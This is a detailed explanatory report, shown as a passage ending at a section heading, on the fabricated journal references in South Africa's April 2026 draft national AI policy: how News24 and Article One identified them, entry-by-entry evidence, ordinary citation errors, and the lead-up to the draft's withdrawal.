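# The fabricated references in South Africa's draft AI policy and the withdrawal of the draft in April 2026

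## The draft policy and how it reached publication

The *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) proposed how the South African state should promote and regulate artificial intelligence. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies wrote it and published it for public comment on 10 April 2026. Its list of 67 references included academic articles that do not exist. The news site News24 reported this on the weekend of 25 April, and on 26 April the department's minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the draft's withdrawal.

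A fabricated reference is a reference to a work that does not exist, whether a person or software made it up, intentionally or not. A hallucination is false output that a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) presents as fact. An invented article can be both, but people fabricated references long before language models existed, and models can also hallucinate other things, such as dates or court rulings.

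Malatsi, the Minister of Communications and Digital Technologies, is the department's political head. Its most senior civil servant is the director-general, a post Omega Shelembe held in an acting capacity in April 2026. On 9 April, Malatsi signed the notice inviting comments and Shelembe signed the foreword. The 86-page draft policy does not name anyone as its drafter. The only other official it names is M. Mashologu, a deputy director-general, to whom the public was to address its comments.

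### Legal standing and contents

The draft policy appeared as Notice 3880 in Government Gazette 54477, part of the state's official publication for laws, drafts and notices. A draft does not become law by appearing there. Malatsi's notice invoked section 85(2)(b) of the Constitution, which covers the power of the President and Cabinet to develop and implement national policy. The law firm Bowmans (2026) told clients that the text was "not binding law" and showed only the government's current approach. Even a final version would not have bound companies directly, because the department intended it as the foundation for later regulations and perhaps an AI Act. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) pointed out that South Africa had no specific AI policy or regulation in the first place, so the withdrawal removed no existing rules.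 The document had political weight, since Cabinet had approved its publication. In June Cabinet also approved the withdrawal, according to *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), a report by the government's news agency, SAnews.

The department proposed seven new bodies. A National AI Commission would coordinate policy, an AI Ethics Board would deal with bias, privacy and fairness, and an AI Regulatory Authority would audit AI systems and issue certifications. People affected by an automated decision could challenge it before an AI Ombudsperson. Where liability was hard to determine, people harmed by an AI system could seek compensation from an AI Insurance Superfund, modelled on the Road Accident Fund, the state scheme that pays victims of traffic accidents. The other two were a National AI Safety Institute and an AI-powered centre for monitoring public services. Existing regulators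 would keep their own fields, such as data privacy and broadcasting, and high-risk systems would face the strictest rules, an idea partly taken from the European Union's AI Act. The drafters grouped these proposals under six "strategic pillars", which ranged from skills training to preserving indigenous languages. Much of the detail was missing, in places on purpose. The department said it had kept phrases such as "establish guidelines/standards" open-ended so that industry and experts could help fill them in.

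### From the 2024 Framework to the Government Gazette

Moonstone's *Cabinet clears draft AI policy for public comment* traces the work back to 2020 and the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The first public texts came in 2024, including a discussion document. Pretorius, Ongeso and colleagues, lawyers at Bowmans who reviewed the episode for IT-Online, reported that some readers thought the document "riddled with errors and unfinished thoughts" while others saw a good first step. This same article appears to be entry 52 in the draft policy's reference list. The department also set up an expert advisory council on AI in April 2024, according to Engineering News' *Deadline looms for comments on framework that will shape South Africa's AI policy*.

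The direct predecessor of the draft policy was the *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024) (the 2024 Framework), which the department described as a first step towards a national policy. Sources give different dates for its publication. The technology news site TechCentral reported its release on 14 August 2024 and wrote that the department wanted to finish formal consultations by the end of September. Engineering News gave 25 October as the publication date and 29 November as the deadline for comments. Most likely, the department released the document a second time and gave people longer to respond. The department used the August date in the draft policy.

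The draft policy reused much of the 2024 Framework. Both documents set out the problem with a "Futures Triangle", a planning method that weighs present pressures (the "push of the present") and hopes for the future (the "pull of the future") against inherited obstacles (the "weight of the past"). Whole paragraphs of that analysis are the same in both documents, apart from an occasional sentence. The drafters also had 32 submissions on the 2024 Framework to work from. They listed 28 of these among their references, including submissions from Microsoft, Huawei, the electricity utility Eskom, the City of Cape Town and the Academy of Science of South Africa. These names lend support to the department's claim that it consulted people outside government.

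The 2024 Framework also sets out how South African policy is supposed to be made, which helps to explain how a faulty reference list could get so far. In the first phase, policy formulation, officials gather evidence, including academic research, which must be "evaluated critically" to make sure that it diagnoses the problem correctly. In the second phase, adoption, the draft goes to the Forum of South African Directors-General, clusters of ministers and Cabinet for approval. According to the framework, this phase is meant to align the policy with the government's wider objectives and collect endorsements. Under this division of work, the department was responsible for checking the sources before any of the approving bodies saw the text.

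The adoption phase took up the first months of 2026:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early February | The draft receives its certificate under the Socio-Economic Impact Assessment System |
| 24 February | The department briefs Parliament |
| 25 March and 1 April | Cabinet approves publication |
| 2 April | The government announces the approval |
| 9 April | Malatsi signs the notice and Shelembe the foreword |
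| 10 April | The draft policy appears in the Government Gazette |
| 10 June, 16h00 | Deadline for comments |

The law firm Michalsons dates the impact assessment certificate to early February. On 24 February the department briefed the National Assembly's portfolio committee on communications and digital technologies, which oversees it. All the clusters of directors-general had also agreed to the draft by then, according to *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026), a summary of the briefing published by another law firm, Baker McKenzie. The firm read this as a sign of broad support across departments. Alfred Mmoto, the deputy director-general who heads policy development and strategy, told the committee that the policy had 14 pillars, TechCentral reported. (The published version has six pillars, divided into 14 "building blocks".) Mmoto expected a council of economic ministers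 to discuss the text in March, and a Cabinet committee after that.

The plan seems to have changed in at least one respect between the briefing and publication, unless the briefing was incomplete. Baker McKenzie understood from the department that there would be no single AI regulator and that existing authorities would share the work. The draft published six weeks later kept the existing authorities but added an AI Regulatory Authority alongside the other new bodies.

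Cabinet considered the draft on 25 March and at a special sitting on 1 April. The South African Cabinet's *Cabinet Statement* (2026) on the two meetings records that Cabinet approved the AI policy along with six bills and seven other plans, policies and reports, including a rail master plan and the Department of Home Affairs' revised white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugee protection. The statement describes the AI policy's aims and pillars in two paragraphs. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, Minister in the Presidency, announced the decision on 2 April in much the same words, according to SAnews' *Draft AI policy approved for publication for public comment* (2026).

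The department was already behind its own schedule when it published the draft. Its explanatory note still assigned completion of the final policy to the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days earlier, on 31 March. The law firm Fasken's *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026) placed the process in the department's "Year 2" and expected a final policy by the end of the 2026/27 financial year. In the explanatory note, the department also called the text a "work-in-progress" and "a point of departure". That was fair warning that the proposals might change, but it does not excuse a faulty reference list, because even a provisional policy should cite only articles that exist.

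### The department's method and the standards it set for others

In a short section on procedure, the drafters wrote that they had followed a "phased, consultative, and evidence-based process" in line with the government's National Policy Development Framework of 2020. They began with desktop research (reading existing material), compared South Africa with international best practice, looked for gaps in existing policy and drew on the report of the presidential commission. They also reported consultations with academics, industry, civil society, grassroots movements and other departments, and credited a "key working group" that had studied the effects of AI on sectors such as health and finance. They did not name the group's members or the people who did the desktop research, and they did not mention using AI tools.

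The draft policy would have required organisations that deploy AI to set up traceable lines of responsibility ending in "a named accountable official or entity". Public-sector systems would have had to be open to audit and meet higher standards of transparency than private ones. People affected by an automated decision would have received a notice in plain language and had a way to contest the decision. Government bodies would have had to report on the AI they deploy.

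The drafters also wanted people involved in critical AI decisions, "especially in Generative AI", the branch that includes text-writing models. They wrote that "AI should not replace human decision-making, particularly in critical government functions". Mmoto had similarly told MPs at the February briefing that officials could not use AI as "just a black box" when, for example, someone applies for a government service. He had also emphasised misinformation produced with AI and the need for guardrails against it, TechCentral reported.

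Critics later applied these standards to the department. DLA Piper wrote that the department's drafters had not followed the principle of "vigilant human oversight" that they championed. The firm's briefing puts that phrase in quotation marks, but the draft policy does not contain it. Most of the policy's provisions deal with systems that make or shape decisions about people, in areas such as credit scoring, law enforcement and health care. The drafters hardly considered officials who use a chatbot to compile a bibliography. They came closest in a passage on public administration, where they called for guidelines on AI in government operations and for training public servants to use it. The criticism therefore rests more on the document's general aims than on any rule in it. It is still reasonable, because the department wanted a named person to answer for what an AI system produces, and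 the public can expect the same for the department's own reference list.

### The reference list and the footnotes

A reference list gives the details of a document's sources so that readers can find and check them. For a journal article, these are the authors, year, title, journal, volume and pages, and often a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the published article. A reference list alone shows only that the writers say they used a work somewhere in the document. A footnote ties a source to a particular statement, so a reader can check whether the source supports it.

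The draft policy has both, and they match poorly. Of its 24 footnotes, 22 support textbook definitions of artificial intelligence, machine learning and deep learning near the beginning. Another accompanies the Futures Triangle, and the last gives the source of a quotation from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes widely used AI principles. There are no footnotes after page 21, so the proposals for new institutions, the risk rules and the plans for schools and data centres have no sources attached to particular claims. Earlier in the document, the drafters put AI's expected contribution to the world economy by 2030 at about 19.9 trillion US dollars, also without a footnote.

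The reference list, in section 11, is longer and more mixed. Its 67 entries divide as follows:

| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions on the 2024 Framework | 28 |
| Works that also appear in a footnote | 15 |
| Other works, with no footnote | 24 |

The last group includes well-known publications, such as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI, as well as law-firm commentary and articles on AI ethics and regulation in Africa. Some entries have a DOI or web address, while others give only a journal, volume and page numbers. The five entries that News24 later printed as fabricated are all in this group. No footnote cites them, so a reader cannot tell which statement in the draft policy, if any, they were meant to support.

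## The fabricated references, one by one

A reference to a journal article is usually quick to check because every issue has a fixed table of contents. If the article isn't listed there and other articles fill the cited pages, the reference is wrong. It could still be an honest mistake, since the article may have appeared in another volume or journal. To rule this out, a checker has to search for the title elsewhere or ask the journal's editors, who can search their whole archive. Not all the suspect entries in the draft policy have been through every check, so the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

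News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) printed five examples and the result of its checks on each. Entries 19 and 22 have the same form, but the article did not include them. These are the details that the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published for all seven:

| No. | Journal, volume, pages | Title | Authors and year |
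|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | *AI Policy Journal* 2(3), 143–156 | Challenges and Opportunities in Regulating AI: Perspectives from South Africa | O. Babatunde and P. Mnguni, 2023 |
| 9 | *South African Journal of Philosophy* 41(2), 207–217 | Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa: Balancing Innovation and Accountability | A. Burman and K. Sewpersadh, 2022 |
| 10 | *AI & Society* 37(4), 565–583 | Artificial Intelligence and Ethics in Emerging Economies: The Case of South Africa | F. Cavaliere, R. McGregor and M. Hersh, 2022 |
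| 19 | *African Journal of Public Affairs* 9(1), 39–52 | Accountability and Transparency in African AI Policies: Lessons from South Africa | A. E. Etale and P. Naidoo, 2021 |
| 22 | *African Journal of Science, Technology, Innovation and Development* 13(5), 677–688 | AI Ethics in South Africa: Implications for Trust and Fairness in AI | I. Fourie and A. Botha, 2021 |
| 33 | *Journal of African Law* 67(1), 95–108 | Digital Rights and AI Governance in Africa: A Focus on Ethical and Legal Challenges | V. Karr and L. Smith, 2023 |
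| 56 | *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* 18(3), 313–329 | The Impact of AI on Social Justice in South Africa | M. Smith and R. Mahomed, 2021 |

### The five published examples

Only the article by Babatunde and Mnguni (entry 5) is attributed to an invented journal. News24 found no evidence that an *AI Policy Journal* exists, and no article with this title in any major journal. There is no editor to ask and no archive to search, so the failed searches are the only evidence of fabrication. They are convincing because a journal that had reached the third issue of its second volume by 2023 would have left traces, such as a website, an editorial board and other articles.

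Burman and Sewpersadh's article (entry 9) supposedly appeared in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, a real journal. That was already a warning sign, because a philosophy journal is an unlikely place for an article on legal frameworks. Dominic Griffiths, the managing editor, told News24 that the journal had never published this article, or anything by an author called Burman. He also called the reference "definitely an AI hallucination". The journal's archive can prove that the article does not exist, but it cannot show who or what invented it, so his claim about AI is an inference, though a reasonable one.

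*AI & Society* is also a real journal, and an article on AI ethics in emerging economies (entry 10) would fit there well. Its editor-in-chief, Karamjit Gill, said he "can't locate the publication of this article". That is more cautious than Griffiths's denial, and Gill could have overlooked the article. But News24 could not find it on Google Scholar either, where articles in established journals almost always appear.

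The News24 article includes no editor's reply about Karr and Smith (entry 33). The reporters checked volume 67, issue 1 of the *Journal of African Law*, a real journal, and did not find the paper. A paper with that title did not seem to appear in any other journal either. They printed the title only up to "Africa", leaving out the subtitle given in the Gazette. This hardly weakens the check, because anyone reading the issue's contents would recognise the paper from either version, and a search for the shortened title would also find the full one.

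The evidence is strongest for Smith and Mahomed (entry 56). Louise Simpson, managing editor of the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, told News24 that the journal had published no article with that title or by that pair of authors "in that, or any other issue". Because her answer covers every issue, it rules out the most likely innocent explanation, that the drafters cited a real article but copied down the wrong volume.

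### A sixth entry, and probably a seventh

News24 wrote that it could not establish beyond doubt how many references were fictitious, but that "at least six were made up". It did not identify the sixth.

The journal cited for Fourie and Botha (entry 22) is real, and volume 13 is its volume for 2021. But the drafters cited pages 677 to 688 of issue 5, which ends at page 661, according to the contents pages on RePEc, a public index of economics research. None of the issue's twelve articles is about AI. Their subjects include small wind turbines in Kenya, electronic health records and dairy farming in Malawi. The cited pages are in issue 6, where they begin partway through an article on student services in Nairobi and end partway through another on what Nigeria can learn from South Korea's innovation system.

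No article with this title, and none by Fourie and Botha, appears in any of the seven issues that RePEc lists for 2021. An editor's confirmation would make the case complete, and in theory the article could exist in some other journal. But there is no sign of that, and the cited pages hold other people's work, so it is safe to count the entry as fabricated. (Johan Fourie, the economic historian who helped News24 check the references, is not the "I. Fourie" of this entry.)

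The same contents pages list real research that the drafters could have used. Issue 3 of that volume has an article by Paul Plantinga and Rachel Adams on open data and information technology in South Africa. An article on people and robots working together in the South African car industry appeared in January 2022.

Entry 19, attributed to Etale and Naidoo, is harder to settle. The *African Journal of Public Affairs* exists and is a quarterly issued on behalf of the African Consortium of Public Administration. But the reference cites volume 9 for 2021, which looks wrong. The journal's front matter for volume 5, number 2 is dated 2012. At one volume a year, volume 9 would have come out in 2016 and volume 14 in 2021.

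Small journals sometimes fall behind, so this is possible. A wrong volume number is a common mistake and does not show that the article is missing. The contents page of volume 9, number 1 or a reply from the editors would largely settle the matter. Without either, entry 19 is probably fabricated, mostly because it looks so much like the other six.

### What the seven have in common

All seven references are about AI in South Africa or in Africa more broadly, and all are dated between 2021 and 2023. Six of the titles have two parts joined by a colon, and the second part tends to be a stock phrase such as "The Case of South Africa" or "Lessons from South Africa". The wording is general enough to fit almost any article on the subject. Every entry lists two or three authors with initials, as well as a volume, issue and page range. The page ranges imply articles of 11 to 19 pages, an ordinary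 length in these fields.

The surnames are plausible too. Naidoo, Mahomed, Botha and Mnguni are all common in South Africa, and Babatunde is a familiar name in Nigeria. Smith appears twice, with different initials. Real researchers may well have some of these names, and they would not be responsible for articles they never wrote. Griffiths and Simpson were the only journal editors who commented on the names, and they said only that these people had not published in their journals.

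None of the seven has a web address or a DOI, which is the quickest way to expose a false reference. The reference list has ten other articles from journals or conference proceedings, and nine of them have a DOI. The tenth, by S. M. Mohammad, has an ISSN instead, the number that identifies a journal. All seven suspect entries also have their titles in quotation marks, which none of the other ten do.

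A careful editor could have picked out the suspect entries from their formatting, before looking anything up. Some articles in the list have quotation marks and no DOI, while others have a DOI and no quotation marks, so the list probably comes from more than one source. The drafters reused all 12 references from the 2024 Framework, none of which has a title in quotation marks. Someone therefore added the seven suspect entries in the twenty months between the two documents.

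### The other titles in quotation marks

The quotation marks do not prove that a reference is false. Four other entries also have them (numbers 7, 21, 27 and 52). None of the four is a journal article, and at least two are real.

Entry 21, Fairbridges' *AI in the Rainbow Nation*, appeared on the law firm's website on 30 August 2024 under the exact title that the drafters gave. Entry 52 is the IT-Online article by Pretorius and colleagues on the 2024 Framework. The drafters named all four authors, including a consultant and a trainee lawyer, in the right order and with the right initials, which suggests that whoever compiled the entry had the article at hand.

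Entry 7 is an article in the newspaper Business Day, which the drafters attributed to the law firm Bowmans and dated 2024. Its existence is unconfirmed but plausible, because Bowmans' lawyers were writing for the press about the 2024 Framework at the time. Three of them published *South Africa takes first steps to crafting AI policy* (2024) on the news site TechCentral on 26 August. But the title in the Gazette, "South Africa's AI Policy Framework and Regulatory Considerations", is as bland as the invented ones. A careless writer could also have attached the wrong newspaper to a real article.

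Entry 27 lists two works under one number, apparently because a line break was lost. One is "Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights in Africa", a 2022 Human Rights Watch publication. The other is "South Africa's AI Policy Framework and Ethical Imperatives", a 2024 IT-Online article. Both publishers exist, but neither work has been confirmed to exist. Because these two works share a number, the 67 numbered entries describe 68 works.

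Whoever added the entries with quotation marks mixed real commentary from August 2024 or later with articles that do not exist, and formatted them all the same way.

### Ordinary errors

Many reference lists contain mistakes, and this one has plenty that have nothing to do with fabrication. Unlike a fabricated reference, one with an ordinary error still leads the reader to a real publication after a little searching.

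Entry 54 cites the standard textbook on AI, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, but drops an "l" from Russell's name and dates the third edition to 2021. The third edition came out in 2009, and the fourth in 2021. The book is still easy to find from the entry. The same mistakes already appear in the 2024 Framework, so the drafters evidently copied the entry without checking it.

They also miscopied the authors' names in entry 40, a McKinsey report on automation. James Manyika has become "Manyika, V. J.", Mehdi Miremadi has become "Merimadi", and "Bisson" appears in the middle without an initial, although the report has no author by that name. The report is real, and the entry links to the German version of McKinsey's website, which suggests that someone had the page open at some point.

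In entry 24, the drafters mistook first names for surnames. Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville wrote the textbook *Deep Learning*, but the entry lists them as "Goodfellow, I., Yoshua, B., & Aaron, C.". It also gives the date as 2017, a year late, and cites the title of a single chapter, which it links to. Bengio's name appears correctly in entry 37, as a co-author of a well-known article in *Nature*, so nobody seems to have compared the two entries. Entry 2 gives the economist Pascual Restrepo the wrong initial, but it also has a working link to a real paper.

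Entry 30 cites ISO/IEC 20546:2019 as a standard on the concepts and terminology of artificial intelligence. That standard exists, but it covers the vocabulary of big data. The international standard for AI concepts and terminology is ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022. The entry therefore combines the number of one standard with something close to the title of the other, a mistake that a person working from memory or a language model could easily make. Because the number belongs to a real standard on a related subject, this is better described as an error than a fabrication, but it is a serious error in a policy meant to help South Africa align with international standards.

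Entry 16, an article by M. M. El Hadi about the background, definitions, challenges and benefits of AI, is probably real but poorly described, and it does not belong in the count of fabrications. Some readers called it fake too, and it does look suspicious because the title is generic and the drafters left out the journal, volume and pages. Unlike the fabricated entries, however, it was already in the 2024 Framework, has no quotation marks, and includes a full web address for a PDF on the Egyptian Knowledge Bank, a platform that hosts Egyptian academic journals. Models can also invent web addresses, so the address is not conclusive. A line break splits the address in the Gazette, so readers who click on it or copy it carelessly may get an error message and conclude that the article does not exist.

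### The footnotes

None of the draft policy's 24 footnotes cites any of the seven suspect entries. The footnotes cite 16 works, several of them two or three times. Footnotes 3, 4 and 5, for example, all cite El Hadi.

No sentence in the draft policy openly depends on a fabricated article, so the department could have deleted all seven entries without changing the main text. That leaves the question of why the entries were there, since nobody can have consulted an article that does not exist.

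Fifteen of the 16 works in the footnotes also appear in the reference list. The exception is in footnote 23, on the Futures Triangle planning method. There the drafters cited "The Futures Triangle: Tracing the outline of the future", a 2008 article attributed to the futurist Sohail Inayatullah, in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, volume 13, issue 2, pages 1 to 10. That issue did come out in 2008, but its contents page lists five articles and two essays, and this is not among them. The journal's other three issues from 2008 do not have it either.

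The cited article does not exist where the drafters placed it, though Inayatullah is a real author and did develop the method. In *The Futures Triangle* (2023), Inayatullah traced it to a workshop at an Australian university in January 1997. The drafters took this 2023 article from the 2024 Framework and listed it correctly, with its DOI, as entry 29. Inayatullah's *Six pillars* (2008), also a real paper, covers a broader approach to thinking about the future. Someone may have blended these two papers from memory, or a language model may have made up a plausible article and attributed it to the right person.

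Footnote 23 therefore belongs with the seven entries, although it is outside the list of 67 and was not among News24's examples. It is also the only apparently false reference that serves a clear purpose in the text. The consequences are small because the reference list includes the correct source for the same method. But the footnote shows that the problem was not confined to the document's last pages.

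Most of the other footnotes cite real works, but many of these are odd choices. The drafters cited a paper on forecasting electricity consumption for the statement that machine learning is a subset of AI. They cited a paper on classifying ultrasound images of the heart for their explanation of supervised and unsupervised learning, the two most basic ways of training a model, and one on predicting share prices in Nepal for a sentence about the use of machine learning in health care, finance and digital markets. Such papers often contain a short introduction to machine learning, so the citations are not false. But they suggest that the drafters used whatever a search produced, when a textbook would have served better and their own list included two.

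### How much of the list was fabricated

Six of the 67 entries are false, but that total includes 28 submissions on the 2024 Framework that the department received itself. The submissions show whom the department heard from, but they are not published research. Without them, six of 39 entries are false, or about 15% instead of 9%.

Without the submissions, 39 entries remain. These include law-firm commentary, reports from international organisations, textbooks and working papers. Only 17 are articles in journals or conference proceedings, or 18 with El Hadi, whose entry has no journal name. The share of fabrications depends heavily on which of these totals one uses:

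| Compared with | Total | If six are fabricated | If seven are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 67 | 9% | 10% |
| All entries except submissions | 39 | 15% | 18% |
| Journal and proceedings articles | 17 | 35% | 41% |
| Journal articles about South Africa or Africa | 7 | 86% | 100% |

DLA Piper told its clients that at least 10% of the references to academic sources were fictitious. This is literally correct but far too low, since 10% of 17 articles would be fewer than two. The firm may have divided seven by the full 67 and described the result as a share of the academic sources. Even if "academic" is defined broadly enough to include El Hadi, the textbooks, the working papers and the papers from online repositories, at least a quarter of the 24 academic works are fabricated.

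The last row of the table is the most damaging for a national policy. None of the ten journal and proceedings articles outside the suspect group is about Africa. They deal with subjects such as deep learning, global digital trends and the Futures Triangle. If entry 19 is also fabricated, the drafters listed no genuine journal article on AI in South Africa or elsewhere in Africa.

The reference list does include other local material: a 2020 working paper by K. Naidoo on digital platforms and employment in South Africa, the report of the presidential commission, and the National Advisory Council on Innovation's 2025 recommendations for a national AI strategy. Together with the submissions, these gave the department a real, if narrow, basis for its proposals. But the listed journal research on AI ethics, social justice, accountability and legal frameworks in South Africa, which are central to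 the draft policy, was almost entirely, perhaps completely, made up.

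## How the fabricated references were found

The reference list was public for two weeks before the first known complaint about it. Malatsi admitted in an interview, quoted in MyBroadband's *I am sorry. It should not have happened. I am embarrassed* (2026), that he had gone through the draft "a lot of times" without noticing anything wrong. On 26 May he told the portfolio committee that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", the news site ITWeb reported. By September he put it more bluntly, in the remark that Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026) uses as its title.

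Early critics outside government had looked mostly at the draft's proposals. TechCentral reported, for example, that the technology investor Stafford Masie had published an open letter objecting that the department wanted many new institutions before the state had committed any money to computing infrastructure. The fabricated references came to light through a small civic organisation that wanted more time to comment and a news site that checked the whole reference list.

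### Article One's letters

Tyronne McCrindle did not set out to find false references. He is the executive director of Article One, a South African public benefit organisation that campaigns for public participation in government. In *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, an article for the news site GroundUp, he describes two letters to Malatsi. The first asked for a longer comment period. It argued that the draft policy was complex, that people from several fields needed to respond to it, and that the department had given too little background on the effects of AI. It also cited the scale of the proposed reforms and the constitutional duty to let the public participate meaningfully.

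Days later, someone told McCrindle that the reference list included a journal that did not exist. This was probably the *AI Policy Journal* in entry 5, the only invented journal among the suspect entries. McCrindle did not name the person, who is the first reader known to have spotted a fabrication.

McCrindle then checked the list more closely and found six suspect sources. When the minister's office replied that it could not commit to extending the comment period, McCrindle wrote back with the six entries. The part of the letter that MyBroadband printed lists them as numbers 5, 9, 10, 19, 22 and 56. Of the six, only entry 19 is still in real doubt.

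The letter's claims about what the entries proved were less careful. It said the six sources "do not in fact exist" but later called them "potentially hallucinated", and it treated them as a sign that someone had used a language model to draft the policy. Six false entries can support a suspicion about how someone compiled the reference list, but they are weak evidence about who or what wrote the other 80 or so pages.

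McCrindle used the discovery to strengthen the original request, arguing in the letter that the department's failure to check its sources was "already an indication of negligence" and that the public now needed extra time to check every reference itself. McCrindle also asked for copies of the 32 submissions on the 2024 Framework, to see how much companies such as Microsoft and Huawei had influenced the policy. The copies would have helped with the checking too, because outsiders can get such submissions only from the department or the people who wrote them.

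### News24's investigation

The News24 journalists W. Brederode and Katharina Moser reviewed all 67 entries. They noted that some were submissions to the government or made no claim to be academic articles, and they concentrated on the journal references. They did not describe the order in which they worked, but their report mentions six kinds of check:

| Check | Entries | What a negative result suggests |
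|---|---|---|
| Look for the journal | 5 | The reference cannot be correct as written |
| Read the contents of the cited issue | 33 | The article is not where the reference places it |
| Search for the title elsewhere | 5, 10, 33 | The drafters did not simply name the wrong journal or volume |
| Ask the journal's editor | 9, 10, 56 | The journal never published the article, if the editor searched the whole archive |
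| Ask an outside scholar | Three, not identified | Another person, checking separately, could not find the articles either |
| Ask the department for proof | The suspect articles | The people who cited an article cannot produce it |

News24 did not report every check for every entry. The checks are convincing together because each covers a mistake that another could leave open.

The request gave the department a chance to prove News24 wrong, since anyone who had used one of the articles could have sent a copy or a link. News24 also asked whether the department had used an AI tool to write the text, the citations or both. The department replied that it was reviewing the list. Its reply, as quoted by News24, included no evidence that any of the articles existed.

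News24 gave only a minimum number of fabricated references and called AI hallucination the "most likely explanation" for them. It made no finding about whether AI had written the body of the draft policy, because the department had not answered that question.

Article One and News24 both named entries 5, 9, 10 and 56. News24 also named entry 33, which Article One had missed, and Article One named entries 19 and 22, which News24 did not print. The seven suspect journal references come from combining the two lists. The differences suggest that neither simply copied the other, although the same anonymous reader could have tipped off both.

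### What the outside scholars added

Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, checked three of the references for News24 and concluded that they did not exist. He then ran the same three through an AI tool, which returned "not found in common academic databases" for all of them. News24 did not identify the three, which may all be among its five published examples, so they cannot be added to the count of fabricated references.

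Fourie's own search is useful confirmation, but the AI check is weak evidence by itself. The tool's answer sounds like the result of a database search, but a language model can generate one like it without searching anything. Fourie did not name the tool or say whether it had looked anything up. He did not mention testing it on references he knew to be real, which would have shown how often it wrongly rejected them. A tool that searches the web and provides links can speed up this work considerably, but a person still has to check the linked pages, since they are the evidence.

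Fourie's university later warned about relying on such tools for references. In a memorandum of 21 May that mentioned the withdrawn policy, its deputy vice-chancellor for research, Moyo (2026), cited studies in which AI tools made referencing errors in roughly 30 to 90% of cases. Those figures are for generating references, so they do not give an error rate for Fourie's check of whether existing references were real, but they are a good reason not to take a model's output about a source on trust.

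Anné Verhoef, a philosophy professor who directs the AI Hub at North-West University, told News24 that fictitious sources in academic work are "indicative of irresponsible use of AI". He said a draft policy with inaccurate sources and no disclosure of AI involvement reflected "possible unethical and irresponsible use of AI".

The word "possible" matters because the department had not yet admitted to using AI. A month later, its director-general told Parliament that two officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. This supports Verhoef's point about disclosure, although editing a text with ChatGPT is different from asking it for sources.

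If the officials had disclosed their use of ChatGPT, reviewers would have had a reason to look at the references more closely. But someone would still have had to look them up, and doing so would have exposed the false ones even without disclosure. Fourie put more weight on the failure to check. He found it unsurprising that a model had hallucinated but was surprised by the apparent lack of oversight. He also expected doubts about the references to spread to the credibility of the whole document.

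### How long a check takes

Moyo warned that fabricated references are hard to detect because they are often correctly formatted, with real authors' names and plausible dates. This makes them hard to spot just by reading the list, but a reader with a web browser can look up a reference in minutes.

Checking a genuine reference can take less than a minute. Entry 53 in the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' list, for example, is an article by Cynthia Rudin on machine-learning models whose workings people cannot inspect. The entry includes a DOI, so a reader can open the article's page and compare the title and author.

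Entry 33, by Karr and Smith, takes longer because it has no DOI. The reader can check it like this:

1. Search for the full title in quotation marks, first in an ordinary search engine and then in Google Scholar. This takes about a minute. Since April 2026 the title also appears in news reports about the scandal, so a result only counts if it leads to the article itself.
2. Go to the website of the *Journal of African Law*, open volume 67, issue 1, and look for the title and for whatever begins on page 95. This takes about two minutes.
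3. Search the journal's website for the title and both authors, in case the volume or issue number is wrong. This takes another two minutes.

That adds up to five minutes, by a rough estimate. Writing to the editor takes little longer, but the reply may take days. News24 needed such replies because it was about to accuse a government department of publishing fictitious sources, and failed searches alone might not have been enough evidence.

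The drafters only needed to leave out any article they could not find, which is easier than proving that an article was fabricated. Moyo's memorandum sets the same standard for students and staff, who must make sure that each reference corresponds to "a real, accessible source".

At these speeds, one person could have checked all 17 journal and proceedings articles in under an hour. Nine have a DOI and would take about a minute each, and the other eight would take about five minutes each. The 22 remaining publications, such as reports, textbooks and law-firm articles, would add less than two hours even at five minutes each. The department could have compared the 28 submissions with its own files. The drafters had twenty months between the 2024 Framework and the draft policy, which was enough time for these checks.

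### The dates, and whether the minister's office knew

McCrindle wrote both letters in the week of 20 April, the first probably early that week, since the tip about the journal came days later. MyBroadband dates the letter about the false sources to Friday 24 April and News24's report to the following day.

The web address of the News24 report contains the date Friday 24 April, which may be when the journalists created the page. The report was out by Saturday 25 April, because Malatsi responded on X that day, according to The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research*. News24 may have prepared the report on Friday and published it on Saturday.

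The activist Zackie Achmat also published part of Article One's letter on X. The page code of MyBroadband's *Fake AI references in South African AI Policy* (2026) refers to one of his posts, apparently this one. X encodes the time of posting in each post's number, which dates that post to about 10:45 on Saturday morning in South Africa. Without an exact time for the News24 report, it is unclear whether the report or Achmat's post appeared first. MyBroadband credits Achmat with publishing the letter and Article One with writing to the minister.

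News24's report includes the department's reply, so the department knew about the suspicions before publication. The minister's office very likely had a warning too, though perhaps only a day before. It had answered McCrindle's first letter that week, so it was evidently reading Article One's correspondence, and the second letter went out on Friday. But no one has established when the office opened that letter or whether Malatsi saw it before the weekend.

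Malatsi's account does not mention Article One. In his withdrawal statement, quoted in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said that the department had begun asking internal questions "following revelations" about the list. In May, according to Moonstone, he told Parliament that the undisclosed use of AI and the unverified references became clear only after News24's reporting had prompted internal checks. This does not necessarily contradict McCrindle. The minister's office could have received the warning on Friday and confirmed it on Sunday, and News24's "reporting" could include the questions it sent before publication. But Article One had given the minister six entry numbers to look up, and checking them would have taken about half an hour.

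## The withdrawal, from first denial to formal notice

The department first told News24 that the errors were minor. Within days, by the evening of Sunday 26 April, Malatsi had announced the withdrawal of the whole draft policy. The withdrawal appeared in the Government Gazette 47 days later.

### The department's first reply

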